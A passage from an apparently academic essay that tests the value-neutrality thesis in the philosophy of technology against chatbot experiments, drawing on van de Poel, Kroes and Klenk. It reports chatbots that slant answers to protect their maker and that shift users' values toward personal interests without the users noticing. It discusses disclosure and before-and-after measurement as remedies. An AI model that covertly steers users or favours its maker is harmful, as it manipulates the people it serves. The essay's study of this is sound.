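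A defender of the value-neutrality thesis has to concede that the defect is in the chatbot and not only in how people use it. On van de Poel and Kroes's account, whether this defect amounts to a value depends on the design. The chatbot would embody partiality if its maker trained it to protect the company, but not if it had the same slant by accident. Finke and Casper cannot tell which happened, so their results are not a clear counterexample to the thesis.

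Van de Poel (2020) extends the account to AI in *Embedding Values in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*. He treats an AI system as a combination of devices, people, institutions, artificial agents and the technical rules that govern those agents. He keeps the distinction between intended, embodied and realised values. Because an AI system can change as it operates, he thinks people have to keep checking whether it still embodies the values they designed it for.

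This distinction applies to the experiment on values. The researchers intended the chatbots to leave people's values alone, but the conversations moved those values towards personal interests. As far as anyone knows, nobody designed the chatbots to do this, so on van de Poel's account they did not embody a preference for personal values. Klenk judges an artefact by what it enables people to do, so he could assess the chatbots without considering their design. But he would need a reason to think the shift was bad, because giving more weight to one's own career is not always a mistake.

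A truly even-handed chatbot would challenge the value-neutrality thesis more than a biased one would. If developers designed a chatbot to treat political opponents fairly, and it did so, on van de Poel's account it would embody fairness, much as a dike embodies safety. A defender of the thesis can answer that even-handedness is only a technical specification, like the accuracy of a scale, and that the concern for fairness belongs to the people who wrote the specification. That answer is no better or worse than the same answer about the dike, so the findings do not refute the thesis.

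The defender can promise only limited neutrality from better design. Engineers can probably remove partiality towards a company, because they can measure it against a clear standard, but they cannot remove all political slant to everyone's satisfaction while people disagree about where the middle is. A chatbot with no influence at all may not be desirable, since people often discuss a decision to find out what matters to them. A more reasonable aim is for a chatbot not to push its users consistently in a direction they have not chosen.

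Disclosure can help when a chatbot cannot be neutral. A notice could warn Maria that the chatbot's maker has an interest in the report about overcharging, and a published system prompt could show her which political judgments its developers made. It would be harder to warn her about a shift in her own values. Participants in the experiment rated the chatbots favourably, and their ratings did not predict whose values had shifted. To find such shifts, developers would have to measure people's values before and after they use a chatbot.
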